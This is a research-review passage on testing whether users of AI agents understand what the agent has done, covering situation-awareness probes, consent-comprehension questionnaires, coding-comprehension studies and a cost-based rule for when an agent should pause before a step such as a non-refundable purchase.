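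*Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) disputes how Endsley reached such figures, responding to a version that appeared before the 2021 print issue. It focuses on a related result, that people with higher awareness scores perform better. Endsley gave a paper the full score if at least one of its correlations between awareness and performance was statistically significant, then averaged only the correlations that were significant or nearly significant.

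This rule makes success likely even when the true relationship is modest. The typical study had 24 participants and reported three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29, one test of that size gives a significant result 41 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of three does so is

1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 0.79.

When Bakdash and colleagues used all 241 correlations from 38 of the papers, the average was 0.29, compared with 0.46 under Endsley's selection. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a separate analysis of 87 studies, also found a moderate link between awareness and performance.

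Bakdash and colleagues add that the sensitivity figures depend on the same "at least one" rule, though they did not recalculate the figures. The 85.5 per cent is therefore probably too high. The lead over SPAM is also less certain than it looks, because a method that asks 10 to 15 questions at every freeze gives a study more chances to find one significant difference.

A moderate link with performance matters little for a detector of comprehension gaps, because performance also depends on skill and luck. A user with a false belief about a trip may happen to give a harmless instruction. A bigger limitation is that these studies compare groups. They show that SAGAT can often be used to tell which of two displays keeps people better informed, but not how reliably a few answers identify one confused person. To identify that person, a designer has to rely mainly on the content of the question.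 If the question is about the exact fact that would change the user's next decision, a wrong answer directly shows a gap in what the user needs to know.

Evidence on SAGAT's reliability is also thin. In one study of nursing students, Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to different questions agree, ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. Low agreement isn't necessarily a fault here, because someone can know about a purchase but have forgotten the permission behind it. That is a good reason not to add the answers into a single score.

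### Why self-rated awareness measures something else

Asking people how aware they were takes much less effort. The best-known scale for this is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which participants fill in after the task. The task doesn't have to be frozen, and the same questions work for almost any job.

But most studies that Moens and colleagues discuss found no significant correlation between SART and probe scores. SART ratings instead rise with people's confidence and workload. They can also depend on the outcome, since people who have just succeeded may decide they must have known what was going on. In one study that recorded the accuracy of each answer and the person's confidence in it, SART ratings rose with confidence but fell as accuracy increased.

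A user who feels well informed about their travel plans may be about to make a duplicate booking. Recording users' confidence is still useful alongside a question that tests their understanding, because it shows whether those who answer wrongly are certain or guessing.

### How consent researchers test understanding

Medical researchers need to know whether volunteers understand a clinical trial before they join it. The questionnaire they use most is the Quality of Informed Consent (QuIC). Its first part has 20 statements about the trial, which the volunteer marks as true, false or unsure, and its second part has 14 questions on how well they think they understood. The whole questionnaire takes about seven minutes.

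*Participants' understanding of a randomized controlled trial (RCT) through informed consent procedures* describes a Japanese version with 16 statements. A correct answer scores 100, "unsure" scores 50 and a wrong answer scores 0, and the final score is the average. The right answer to four of the statements is "disagree", so that people who agree with everything don't get full marks.

The reversed statements are worth copying, but the averaging is not, because it can hide a serious misunderstanding. A volunteer who gets 15 statements right but wrongly believes they can never leave the trial would still score about 94. Giving half marks for "unsure" also places it midway between knowing and being wrong, although a user who is unsure about what an agent is doing may be nearly as safe as one who knows.

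*Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials* (Faisal, Wade and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 148 studies that measured this kind of understanding. The studies did not all measure the same thing. Some tested recall, others tested comprehension, and some counted satisfaction. Only three tools were rated highly for the evidence behind them, and QuIC was not one of them. Faisal and colleagues call QuIC's quality low in their results but moderate in their conclusion. They suggest that researchers choose QuIC because it is quick.

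Of the three best-rated tools, only the Digitised Informed Consent Comprehension Questionnaire involves questioning participants. Researchers developed it for people with little schooling in The Gambia. An interviewer reads the questions aloud in the participant's language, which takes about 22 minutes. With the second tool, P-QIC, observers rate the consent conversation. Its developers tested it on scripted videos with actors. *Informed consent in randomised controlled trials* introduces the third, the Participatory and Informed Consent measure (PIC), which researchers use to score recordings of real recruitment appointments. They rate what the recruiter explained separately from the understanding the patient expressed. This avoids a quiz, but it takes 56 minutes per recording, and there is little to score if the patient says little. A log of a user's messages to an agent has the same limitation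 when the user writes little.

About a third of the studies tested people's understanding after they had consented, some of them months later. Only 12 tested it beforehand, which let the researchers correct misunderstandings before anyone enrolled. Faisal and colleagues call for a short, well-tested tool that works during the consent conversation. Users of AI agents need the same kind of tool during a task, because checking their understanding after an agent has bought something is too late to prevent the purchase.

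### Probing users of an agent: the TaskVM study

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, October 2026) is the closest test of probes with agents. It introduces TaskVM, an interface for agents that operate ordinary apps by clicking and typing. Next to the live app, TaskVM shows what the user wants to change, what must stay as it is, and what the app currently displays. It also marks which actions the user can still reverse. This display is close to the template for the travel booking.

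Thirty-seven people, mostly students and researchers, did three tasks with TaskVM and three with an ordinary chat window beside a view of the app. Yang and colleagues had recorded the agent's steps in advance and replayed them, so both interfaces showed the same actions and errors. In one task, the agent had to change the user's reply to a daily meeting from "accept" to "tentative". The calendar changed after the agent had picked the entry but before it acted.

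During some of the tasks with a change of this kind, participants answered three multiple-choice questions, one each on committed effects (what the agent had already changed), the effective goal (what it was now trying to achieve), and "governance facts" (presumably what the agent had to protect and what the user could still control). Before seeing the questions, participants gave a single confidence rating from 0 to 100 for the whole set. Yang and colleagues had fixed the correct answers before the study began.

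| | TaskVM | Chat window |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of three questions answered | 22 | 20 |
| Individual questions right | 56 of 66 (84.8%) | 44 of 60 (73.3%) |
| Sets with all three right, among those with a confidence rating | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 9 of 20 (45.0%) |
| Average confidence | 70.4% | 70.8% |
| Overconfidence gap | 13.2 points | 25.8 points |

Participants were equally confident with both interfaces, so a designer who had asked only about confidence would have seen no difference.

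### Reading the overconfidence gap

The overconfidence gap is the difference between how sure people are and how often they are right. Yang and colleagues calculate it as

gap = average confidence − percentage of sets with all three answers right.

For the chat window this gives 70.8 − 45.0 = 25.8 points. For TaskVM it gives 13.2 points, allowing for rounding.

The calculation compares confidence with how often participants got every question right. If it used accuracy on individual questions instead, confidence would be lower than accuracy with both interfaces, by about 14 points for TaskVM and 3 for the chat window, and the same participants would look underconfident. The right comparison depends on what participants meant by their rating. Someone who says 70 may mean a 70 per cent chance of getting everything right, which matches the formula, or may expect to get about 70 per cent of the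 questions right, which does not.

The gap also depends on the number of questions. If a user has an 85 per cent chance of getting each question right, and the questions are independent, the user has about a 61 per cent chance of getting three out of three right and about a 44 per cent chance of getting five out of five. Going from three questions to five would make the same user look 17 points more overconfident. A designer can avoid both problems by asking for a confidence rating after each question and comparing it with whether that answer was right.

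An average can also hide users who are certain and wrong. If one user is certain and wrong while another has no confidence and is right, the average gap between their confidence and accuracy is zero. A detector therefore needs to check each user individually.

Even with a perfect formula, the study has too few answers to show that TaskVM improves understanding. Only eight people answered a set of questions with both interfaces. Three did better with TaskVM, two with the chat window, and three did equally well, which chance might produce (p = 1.0). The other answers come from different people for each interface, who may also differ in ability. Each set of answers also moves the chat window's result by five percentage points. If three more chat users had got all their answers right, the chat window's gap would have been 10.8 points, smaller than TaskVM's. Yang and colleagues therefore describe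 the difference without claiming that TaskVM caused it.

Participants left six sets of questions unanswered with the chat window and three with TaskVM, often because they kept chatting past the point where the questions appeared. If the people who missed questions were following the task less closely, the true difference may be larger than the table shows.

The ratings of trust and control gave clearer results. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 5.54 with TaskVM and 4.36 with the chat window, a statistically significant difference. People also felt more in control with TaskVM. These ratings show that users liked the interface, but if trust rises more than understanding, users may check less than they should.

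### Four questions for the travel booking

A probe must be relevant and clearly worded, and its answer must be clearly right or wrong. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* takes these requirements from Endsley's work. *Situational Awareness Prediction for Remote Tower Controllers* shows one way to write the questions, which is to list the steps in handling an aircraft, mark each as perceiving, understanding or predicting, and write questions to match. For an agent, the template already lists the steps.

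The questions below are for the moment after the agent has bought the Friday trip. Each also offers "Not sure".

| What it tests | Question and options | Right answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is the status of the Friday trip? *Not booked / On hold / Bought* | Bought (from the receipt) | The user thinks the choice is still open |
| Comprehension | If you dropped the Friday trip now, what would it cost you? *Nothing / Part of the price / $385* | $385 (from the fare conditions) | The user doesn't know about the purchase, or thinks it is refundable |
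| Projection | If you type "Book the Saturday one" now, what will you have? *The Saturday trip only / Both trips / A hold on the Saturday trip* | Both trips (from the agent's booking rules) | The user expects a first purchase, a swap or a hold |
| Permission | How much could the agent spend on trips today without asking you? *Nothing / At most $400 altogether / More than $400 altogether* | More than $400 altogether (from the payment settings) | The user has forgotten the permission, or thinks the limit covers the total |

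The scoring key has three results. A right answer means the agent can carry on, at least as far as that fact is concerned. "Not sure" means the user knows something is missing, so the agent should supply it. A wrong answer is a comprehension gap, and the agent should correct it before taking any step that depends on that fact. The scores should stay separate, because a user who misses only the question about the Saturday trip scores 75 per cent but will still buy two trips.

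When a question has three options, a user who guesses has a one-in-three chance of being right. A right answer therefore multiplies the odds that the user knows the fact, rather than guessing, by at most three. A "not sure" option reduces guessing, provided that choosing it has no penalty. Users with a firm false belief don't guess, and will usually pick the option that matches it.

Wording can ruin a probe. Here are two versions of the perception question:

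- **Bad:** "Do you understand that the agent has bought the non-refundable Friday trip?"
- **Good:** "What is the status of the Friday trip?"

A bad question states what the agent did, such as making a purchase, and then asks whether the user understands it. Almost everybody will say yes, including those who learned about the purchase from the question. It could work as a notification, but it can't show what the user believed before reading it. "How much did the agent pay for the Friday trip?" has the same fault, though less obviously, because it reveals that the agent paid.

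One question can also reveal the answer to another. For example, the option "Both trips" hints that the user already has one. A tester who asks all four questions should therefore follow the order in the table, show one question at a time and prevent participants from going back. Open questions, such as asking people to explain the facts in their own words (teach-back), avoid these hints, but somebody then has to judge the answers.

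The correct answers need as much care as the questions. Yang and colleagues could set theirs in advance because they knew every step of the recording. With a live agent, the software has to work out the correct answer when it asks the question, using receipts and settings rather than the agent's own account. It also has to save that answer in case the task moves on while the user is thinking.

### What the questions cost

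Every question uses up some of the time the user hoped to save by delegating. A SAGAT session with two-minute freezes every few minutes is acceptable in a laboratory but would be too disruptive for somebody booking a holiday. Users would probably start clicking through the questions, as many do with approval prompts.

Questions also teach people what to watch. *Underload on the Road*, which discusses how to measure drivers' attention in partly automated cars, warns that drivers who expect to report how often their mind wandered may start monitoring their thoughts. Similarly, a user who has answered a question about the status of a trip may look for the receipt next time. This helps the user, but it is a problem in an experiment because participants become better informed than ordinary users. Users can learn just as much from the timing of a question. If an agent asks only after it has spent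 money, they will soon learn that a question means a purchase.

Questions during a task will make some people feel that they are being tested, and they may resent it or look up the answers to avoid seeming foolish. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* describes an experiment in which a short questionnaire about attention appeared about every two minutes. The researchers told participants that they would not use it to judge performance, which made people less reluctant to admit that they had been distracted. An agent can similarly explain why it is asking, for example by saying, "I want to be sure we have the same picture before I pay."

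### How many to ask, and when

No study has established how often an agent should ask its users questions. The research on SAGAT and the drawbacks described above suggest that the rules should differ between product testing and ordinary use.

A test aims to find out what people believe, so the tester can interrupt them. Freezing the task at random moments to ask questions is better than asking at the end, when participants have seen how the task turned out. But random freezes can miss the most important moments, so the tester should also place some shortly after important changes. Other freezes should come when nothing has changed, so that participants can't treat the question as a clue that something has changed. Practice questions should be about a different task, so that they don't reveal which facts to watch.

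In ordinary use, the aim is to prevent a mistake, and simply telling the user the missing fact is often enough. A question is worth the interruption only when the agent needs evidence that the user has taken the fact in. Some reasonable rules are:

- Ask only if a fact in the standard has changed since the user's last message and a false belief about it could cause a loss that the agent can't undo.
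- Ask one question, preferably about what the user's next instruction will lead to. The travel user is unlikely to answer "Both trips" without knowing about the first purchase.
- Ask between steps, or when the user returns, and before acting on the instruction that depends on the answer.
- Give the right answer immediately afterwards, with the receipt or setting that supports it.
- Don't ask about the same fact again until it changes.

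These rules will miss users whose false beliefs concern something the designer left out of the standard. A company can look for such beliefs by asking one question in a small random sample of sessions, whether or not anything seems wrong. It would need about 400 answers to the same question to estimate, within five percentage points, the share of users who are wrong about a fact. That is far more than the 42 sets in the TaskVM study, but a popular product could collect them in a day. The company should also report how many people skipped the question, since they may be the ones who were not following the task.

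## Testing understanding after the work is done

Questions during a task interrupt the user, so they can cover only a few facts. Once the agent has finished, a tester can ask much more, and the user's understanding still matters because somebody may have to check the work, change it or explain it to a colleague. Researchers have done most of this testing on software, where the code is still available and questions about its behaviour have definite answers.

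### Comprehension debt and cognitive debt

Comprehension debt is the gap between what software does and what the people responsible for it understand. The name adapts technical debt, the programmer Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor for shipping immature code quickly and having to rework it later.

Writers use "cognitive debt" and "comprehension debt" loosely for closely related ideas. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources, most of them articles by working developers, and defines cognitive debt as the accumulated gap between the understanding a person or team has and the understanding their work requires. Some of its sources use "comprehension debt" for one developer's gap and "cognitive debt" for a team's. Other researchers use "cognitive debt" for a decline in a person's own mental effort and skills. *How Do Practitioners Build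 SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses "comprehension debt" more narrowly, for code that developers knowingly accept before they can explain, change and maintain it safely.

Under any of these definitions, a person can be in debt without having a comprehension gap. A developer who knowingly accepts code without reading it may have no false beliefs about it. Problems start when they have to act on the code and guess wrongly about what it does.

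### Students who built a game with an agent

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. They randomly assigned each student one of two AI tools, both running on GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's files, showed each change for approval and summarised what it had done. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the student's code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Students had up to 50 minutes, and the researchers did not tell them that questions would follow.

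A fixed quiz would not have worked, because every student ended up with different code. The researchers instead wrote question templates and had another model, GPT-5.2, fill them in from each student's own files and write plausible wrong answers. Students then answered 12 questions, three of each kind, and could see none of their code except the snippets in the questions:

- **Names:** which of these functions, page elements and style rules are in your code?
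- **Own code:** which of these two snippets, which do the same thing, is yours?
- **Purpose:** what is this piece of code for?
- **Change:** what would happen to the website if this line were different?

To check that the wording did not give the answers away, the researchers had two students try 12 recall questions without having seen the code. The students got 38 per cent right, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers also checked samples of the questions from the study itself. The answer key matched the student's code in 94 to 100 per cent of the recall questions, depending on the type, and was correct for all 40 of the purpose and change questions sampled.

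| Kind of question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 70.1% | 79.3% |
| Own code | 59.3% | 96.0% |
| Purpose | 63.0% | 86.0% |
| Change | 74.1% | 75.0% |

Agent users did little better than guessing when they had to pick out their own code. This is the largest difference in the table, but it partly reflects memory, since people who typed a line will probably recognise it even if they didn't understand it. The questions about purpose are better evidence that agent users understood less.

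The two groups did almost equally well on the change questions. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users still understood how the website behaved even though they didn't know the code. The second explanation seems more likely, because both groups got a quarter of the answers wrong. But with so few students, the true difference could still be roughly 18 points in either direction.

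Students then had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. Everyone used the chatbot for this, so nobody could hand the work to an agent. The two groups did about equally well. The agent users had started with a more complete game. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate that this raised their scores by about 18 points out of 100, while their weaker understanding lowered them by about 20. These two estimates are less certain than the overall result because only the tools were assigned at random, and students' understanding could not be.

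Agent users' scores also varied with their habits, although the groups compared were small and some students appear in more than one. Those who copied the task's requirements into their prompts averaged 65.4 per cent on the questions, compared with 74.3 per cent for those who reworded the requirements in technical terms. The six who accepted changes automatically by sending another prompt averaged 61.5 per cent, and the seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 77.7 per cent. Those seven had also done better on a web programming test before the task, which may explain some of the difference. Their average was still below the chatbot users' average of about 84 per cent.

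Six students asked the agent to explain the code, and they averaged only 63.5 per cent. They may have asked because they were already confused. A request for an explanation therefore doesn't prove that the user ended up understanding.

Students' ratings of their own understanding were fairly accurate. Agent users rated theirs lower than chatbot users did, and across both groups the ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in scores. In research on pilots and drivers, self-ratings of situation awareness have been much less accurate, possibly because students know whether they have read their code, while a pilot may not know that a mode has changed. Some of the match between students' ratings and scores may also come from the difference between the two groups. A low rating can be a reason to test someone's understanding, but the test is still needed to find out which facts they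 have wrong.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and current agents are far more capable. They can work for much longer without the user, which could leave the user knowing even less, but they may also write clearer code and better summaries. The students also had little reason to care about the game once they had earned their course credit. Developers who will have to maintain a program may read it more closely.

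### Looking for planted errors

Another way to test understanding is to damage the finished work and see whether people notice. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) did this in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* with 35 students, academic staff and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java program alone, wrote a second with a chat model's help, and only read the description of a third. The programs did simple jobs such as calculating an invoice.

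The experimenter then planted four errors in each program the participant had produced and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. A typical error changed a plus to a minus or reversed a condition. Participants had to find the errors by reading. The researchers had told them the study was about code quality and efficiency, so that they wouldn't study their code unusually closely.

| | Wrote it alone | Produced it with the chat model | Had never seen it |
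|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Time per error found, after statistical adjustment | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Share of marked errors that were not errors | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Participants understood generated code much better than unfamiliar code. They understood it somewhat less well than their own code, and this difference was statistically significant (p = 0.043). The chat model saved them about ten minutes of programming on average, and they spent only an extra 30 seconds searching. Missing more errors is the bigger problem, since one wrong invoice formula could do far more damage than the ten minutes saved are worth.

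Memory accounts for part of the result. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59.3 per cent of the errors they found in their own programs, compared with 34.3 per cent in the generated ones. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that the test may measure recall as well as comprehension. The advantage of remembering their own code would probably shrink over time, but participants searched for the errors in the same session in which they wrote the code.

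The experiment used a chat model, Qwen3-32B, rather than an agent. Participants had to ask for code, copy it into the program and make it fit, which gave them several chances to read it. Someone whose agent edits the files directly may be closer to the participant who has never seen the code. Participants who kept more of the model's code and copied more of the task description into their prompts took longer to find each error, which is weak evidence for this. Balepur and colleagues saw the same pattern with copied prompts.

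Here too, people who rated their understanding higher did better. Each extra point on a five-point scale went with about 20 per cent less time per error. But 18 of the 33 people who gave ratings rated their understanding of their own code and the generated code the same, so many of them did not notice a difference at the time. Ten said they had checked the generated code only superficially, including one who stopped once the tests passed.

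### Learning a new library, and studies that found no loss

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what people learn while AI helps them. They had 52 developers complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution. All then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI. Anthropic, which supported the research, reports average scores of 50 per cent with the assistant and 67 per cent without it. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time.

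Participants who generated code and then asked the assistant questions about it scored 86 per cent on average, while those who relied on it to fix one error after another scored 24 per cent. The groups were small and participants chose their own approach, so these figures don't show that the approach caused the scores. The study also tested knowledge of the Trio library rather than of the participants' own programs, and a developer could forget how Trio works but still know what the agent built with it.

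Some studies found no clear loss of understanding. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar web application, first alone and then with GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. The students worked faster and passed more automated tests with Copilot, but their comprehension scores barely changed (p = 0.59). However, everyone used Copilot second, so what they learned about the application while working alone could have hidden a loss. After writing some code, students with higher comprehension went back to look at the code 4.7 times as often as the others. Oertel and colleagues describe another experiment, by Alakmeh and colleagues, in which 21 people showed no major difference with and without AI, but those who let the AI steer their work struggled to understand that work.

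Studies with 15 or 21 participants could easily miss a moderate effect, so these results do not contradict the larger experiments. All of the results are consistent with people losing more understanding when they write or inspect less of the work themselves. How much understanding people lose with current agents is unknown.

### Preserving understanding with a map of the project

If reading every change takes too long, an interface might help users keep track of the whole project. In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) built a programming interface with a graph beside the chat window. The graph has up to about eight boxes, each representing something the software does, with arrows showing how the parts work together. A box blinks while the agent is working on the files behind it and stays highlighted after a change. Users can open a box for details or use it to request a change.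 An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, draws the graph from the code, so the graph could contain mistakes.

Sixteen developers completed three tasks that built on one another, eight with the graph and eight with the chat window alone. They then answered nine questions about the project. They could consult the interface while answering but could not ask the agent anything. The main score covered the features they had asked the agent to build.

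| | With the graph | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Median main score, out of 16 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Points for how parts work together, whole group | 37 | 27 |
| Points for exact locations in the code, whole group | 7 | 17 |
| Median extra time on the later tasks, compared with the first | 0.4 min | 4.5 min |

The two groups earned the same total of 44 points for the features they had built, but graph users earned more of them for relationships and fewer for locations. That tradeoff could help someone supervising an agent, because the agent can find the right line but may not notice that a change will break another part of the project. The evidence is weak, though, because the groups were tiny, chance could explain all the differences in comprehension, and an AI model scored the answers without a human checking them. The steadier pace of graph users is the clearest result, but Chou and colleagues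 treat it as exploratory.

Both groups passed every automated test on every task but earned only about a third of the available points for understanding the features that had passed. All eight graph users also admitted that, even with the graph, they accepted at least some changes without really checking them.

### Using the method for bookings, spreadsheets and letters

*A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) lists four ways researchers assess how well people understand code: asking them for information about it, asking for opinions such as a better name for a function, asking them to rate their confidence, and having them edit the code or correct its defects. Most of these methods can be used for other kinds of delegated work too. The table applies Balepur and colleagues' questions and follow-up task to three examples.

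| Test | Travel booking | Budget spreadsheet | Letters to suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Which trips did the agent book? | Which sheets did it change? | Which suppliers did it write to? |
| Purpose | Why did it choose a fare with a bag? | What is the "adjusted" column for? | Why does the printer's letter mention March? |
| What would change if | If you cancelled the flight out, what would happen to the flight back? | If the exchange rate rose, which totals would change? | If the printer accepted the offer, what would you owe? |
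| Task without the agent | Move the return to Monday | Add next month's figures | Answer the printer's reply |

Recall questions are easy to write and mark, but people can remember the facts without understanding their consequences. A user might correctly list the two Lisbon trips an agent booked and not know that neither is refundable. People can also forget details that don't matter, such as the name of a spreadsheet tab they will never open. A low score then makes them look more confused than they are.

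Purpose questions test whether the user knows why something is there. But a user can often guess the answer from a label, and may describe what they asked for rather than what the agent did. For example, if the "adjusted" column should correct for inflation but its formula leaves out one year, a user who answers "it corrects for inflation" has described the column's intended purpose but missed the mistake.

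Questions about what would change most closely resemble the decisions a user will face. But they cover only the changes the tester thinks of, and users can answer some of them from general knowledge. Many travellers know that missing the flight out often cancels the flight back, even if they haven't looked at their booking.

A task without the agent shows whether the user can carry on alone, but the result depends on more than understanding. Someone may add a month to a well-organised spreadsheet by copying the last one, with no idea how the totals work. Someone else may know exactly what the agent did and fail because they have never written a formula. A tester can partly separate understanding from these other factors by measuring people's skills beforehand, as Balepur and colleagues did, and by including a group that did the original work by hand. People should work on a copy so that their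 mistakes don't damage a real budget.

Planting an error tests whether the user would notice that the work is wrong, which none of the four covers directly. A tester could change one formula and ask the user to check the sheet. Finding the error doesn't prove that the user understands the rest, and telling people that there are errors makes them look harder than they normally would.

A tester can write the questions by filling in templates with details from the receipts, formulas and sent messages, then check each answer against those records. Somebody who has not seen the work should also try the questions. If that person does better than chance, some answers can be guessed from the wording or from general knowledge. As with questions during a task, testers should let users look things up only if they would do so when using the work. Repeating the test a few weeks later would also help,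 because by then a user is more likely to need the knowledge and may have forgotten it.

### Whether automated tests make understanding unnecessary

Some developers doubt that people need to understand the code. Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build programming agents and surveyed another 80. One interviewee compared AI to compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. Programmers distrusted compilers at first and checked their output, but most eventually stopped reading or writing machine code. The interviewee also proposed keeping the specifications and automated tests and treating the code as disposable. If something breaks or becomes outdated, an agent writes a new version and the tests check it. Lyu and colleagues call this regenerative software, and 67.1 per cent of those surveyed rated it as effective. Only 53.9 per cent said the same of handing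 poorly understood code back to an AI to repair, the lowest rating of any practice in the survey.

The comparison with compilers is imperfect because a compiler must follow a programming language's precise rules, while an agent fills the gaps in an English request with assumptions that the user may never see. Automated tests catch a wrong assumption only if somebody thought to test for it. Eighteen of the 20 interviewees said they lacked a trustworthy way to tell whether an agent's output was good, and some pointed out that existing tests can be incomplete or out of date.

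The main reply is that people need to understand the work when something breaks. In an article that Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed, a developer says that a ten-minute fix can become a four-hour investigation if nobody understands the system. Another interviewee in Lyu and colleagues' study described moving ahead with code that worked, then having no idea where to begin when it needed restructuring. These are individual accounts, and nobody has measured how often such delays cancel out the time agents save. Agents are also getting better at repairs, which weakens the argument when an agent can find and fix the fault alone. The argument remains strong when the fault is in the user's request, because the agent may repair the program perfectly and still do the wrong thing.

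The double booking in Lisbon illustrates both positions. An automated rule that allowed only one trip per weekend would have stopped the second purchase, even if the user had understood nothing. But someone would have had to foresee the problem to write that rule, and the same rule would block a user who wanted a second ticket for a friend. Rules work well for requirements that people can state in advance, but for other requirements someone has to know what the agent did.

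Few people on either side want developers to understand every line. Tavantzis and colleagues recommend preserving the knowledge that later work will need and making sure more than one person has it. Developers in their sources accept a shallow understanding of short-lived prototypes, but want people to stay closely involved with code that handles payments, logins or the deletion of data. Some propose a comprehension gate, a rule that nobody may add AI-written code to a project until they can explain it. In one version, the agent quizzes the developer and refuses to save the change until the answers are good enough. Tavantzis and colleagues report no measurements of how well these gates work. They advise organisations not to use comprehension scores to judge individual employees, because people who expect a penalty for a low score will hide what they don't understand.

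## Deciding when the agent should pause

Testing users' understanding after the work is finished is too late to prevent an unwanted non-refundable purchase or the deletion of an archive. Before a step like that, the agent may need to stop and make sure the user knows what is about to happen. But every stop takes up the user's time, and the agent can't be certain whether the user has misunderstood anything. A designer can treat this as a decision under uncertainty and compare the expected loss from stopping with the expected loss from carrying on.

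### The pause rule

An agent should pause before a step when

p × r × L > c

where:

- p is the probability that the user has a comprehension gap about this step;
- r is the chance that pausing prevents the loss if there is a gap;
- L is the loss if the agent goes ahead despite the gap;
- c is the cost of interrupting the user.

The expected loss is p × L if the agent carries on and c + p × (1 − r) × L if it pauses, where the second term covers the gaps that the pause fails to fix. Pausing therefore has the lower expected loss whenever p × r × L is greater than c.

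Suppose the travel agent is about to buy a non-refundable $200 ticket. There is a 15 per cent chance that the user expects a free hold instead, and a 60 per cent chance that a pause would clear this up in time. The interruption takes time and attention worth about $2 to the user. Pausing prevents an expected loss of 0.15 × 0.6 × $200 = $18, well above $2, so the agent should pause.

Now suppose the agent is about to reword a draft email that the user can still edit. If a misunderstanding would cost $3 of editing time, the product is 0.15 × 0.6 × $3 = $0.27, so the agent should continue.

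*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses similar reasoning for an agent that is unsure what its user wants. The agent estimates how much an answer would improve the result, subtracts a penalty for asking, and compares this with acting immediately. The calculation also depends on whether the user can correct the action afterwards. The pause rule covers the reverse problem, in which the user may be wrong about the agent.

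### Where the numbers could come from

The loss L is easiest to estimate for purchases, where it is roughly the price minus any refund. Family photographs have no such price, so a designer could give losses like this a very high value. In practice, the agent would then always pause before deleting photographs.

To estimate p, a company can start with the share of users who answer a question about the fact incorrectly, then adjust it for signals in the user's messages. Suppose 5 per cent of users are wrong about holds. If a user sends a message that confused users are three times as likely to send as other users, p rises to about 14 per cent. The agent's error rate is not a substitute for p, because a user can have a false belief even when the agent follows its rules perfectly, as happened in the Lisbon double booking.

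To estimate r, researchers have to plant a problem and see whether people fix it when the agent stops. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising programming agents, separately measures how carefully participants thought they had checked, what checking they visibly did, and whether they resolved a planted defect, which is the only one of the three results that measures r.

Earlier experiments suggest that r varies widely. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, while people using Hossain and colleagues' consent ledger refused 75.8 per cent of unsafe requests. With r at 0.136, the expected loss the pause prevents for the $200 ticket falls from $18 to about $4, though the pause is still worthwhile.

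The value of r also depends on whether anyone answers. *SecODD* (2026), a framework for AI agents that defend computer networks, defines the probability that a qualified person overrides the agent within a set time. A company can estimate this probability from its logs and from whether somebody is on call. For the ticket, an r of 0.6 could come from a 75 per cent chance that the user answers in time and an 80 per cent chance that the answer prevents the loss.

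The cost c covers more than the seconds spent reading a message. *LHAW* (2026), which studies unclear instructions in long tasks, lists the user's broken concentration, the delay while waiting for a reply, and the loss of trust when an agent asks too many questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) scores each session by its result minus λ times its demand on the user's attention, where λ is how much of the result a user would give up to reduce that demand by one unit. The score deducts more for a question whose answer is unlikely to be useful.

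Approval fatigue adds to this cost. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that too many approval requests can reduce safety, so a designer who counts only the time spent on each pause will set c too low.

The best time to ask can change considerably with the cost of asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for an answer itself or ask a person. When asking costs 1.5 units or less, the best policy is to ask immediately. At a cost of 3 units, the agent should search once before asking, at 8 it should search three times, and at 60 it should search six times.

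### How much errors in p matter

The smallest p that justifies a pause is c / (r × L), found by dividing both sides of the rule by r × L. The table uses the same r of 0.6 and c of $2 as before. It adds a refundable ticket, with an expected loss of $20 because the user might miss the refund deadline.

| Step | L | p × r × L when p is 15% | A pause is worthwhile when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a non-refundable ticket | $200 | $18.00 | 1.7% |
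| Buy a refundable ticket | $20 | $1.80 | 16.7% |
| Reword an editable draft | $3 | $0.27 | Never (p would have to exceed 100%) |

The designer doesn't need a precise p for the first and last rows. For the non-refundable ticket, the agent should pause even if the true probability is just over a ninth of the estimate. For the draft, the agent should carry on even if it knows the user has misunderstood, because the interruption would be worse than the mistake. Small errors matter for the refundable ticket, where raising p from 15 to 20 per cent changes the decision.

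The most dangerous error is setting p too low before an expensive step. Suppose a detector treats silence as understanding and sets p at 1 per cent, when 5 per cent of silent users are wrong. For the $200 ticket, the agent calculates that the benefit of pausing is $1.20 and continues, when the true benefit is $6 and it should have paused. Since confidently wrong users often send no signals, p for a silent user should never fall below the share of silent users found to be wrong when the company asks them.

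### Scheduling checks over a long task

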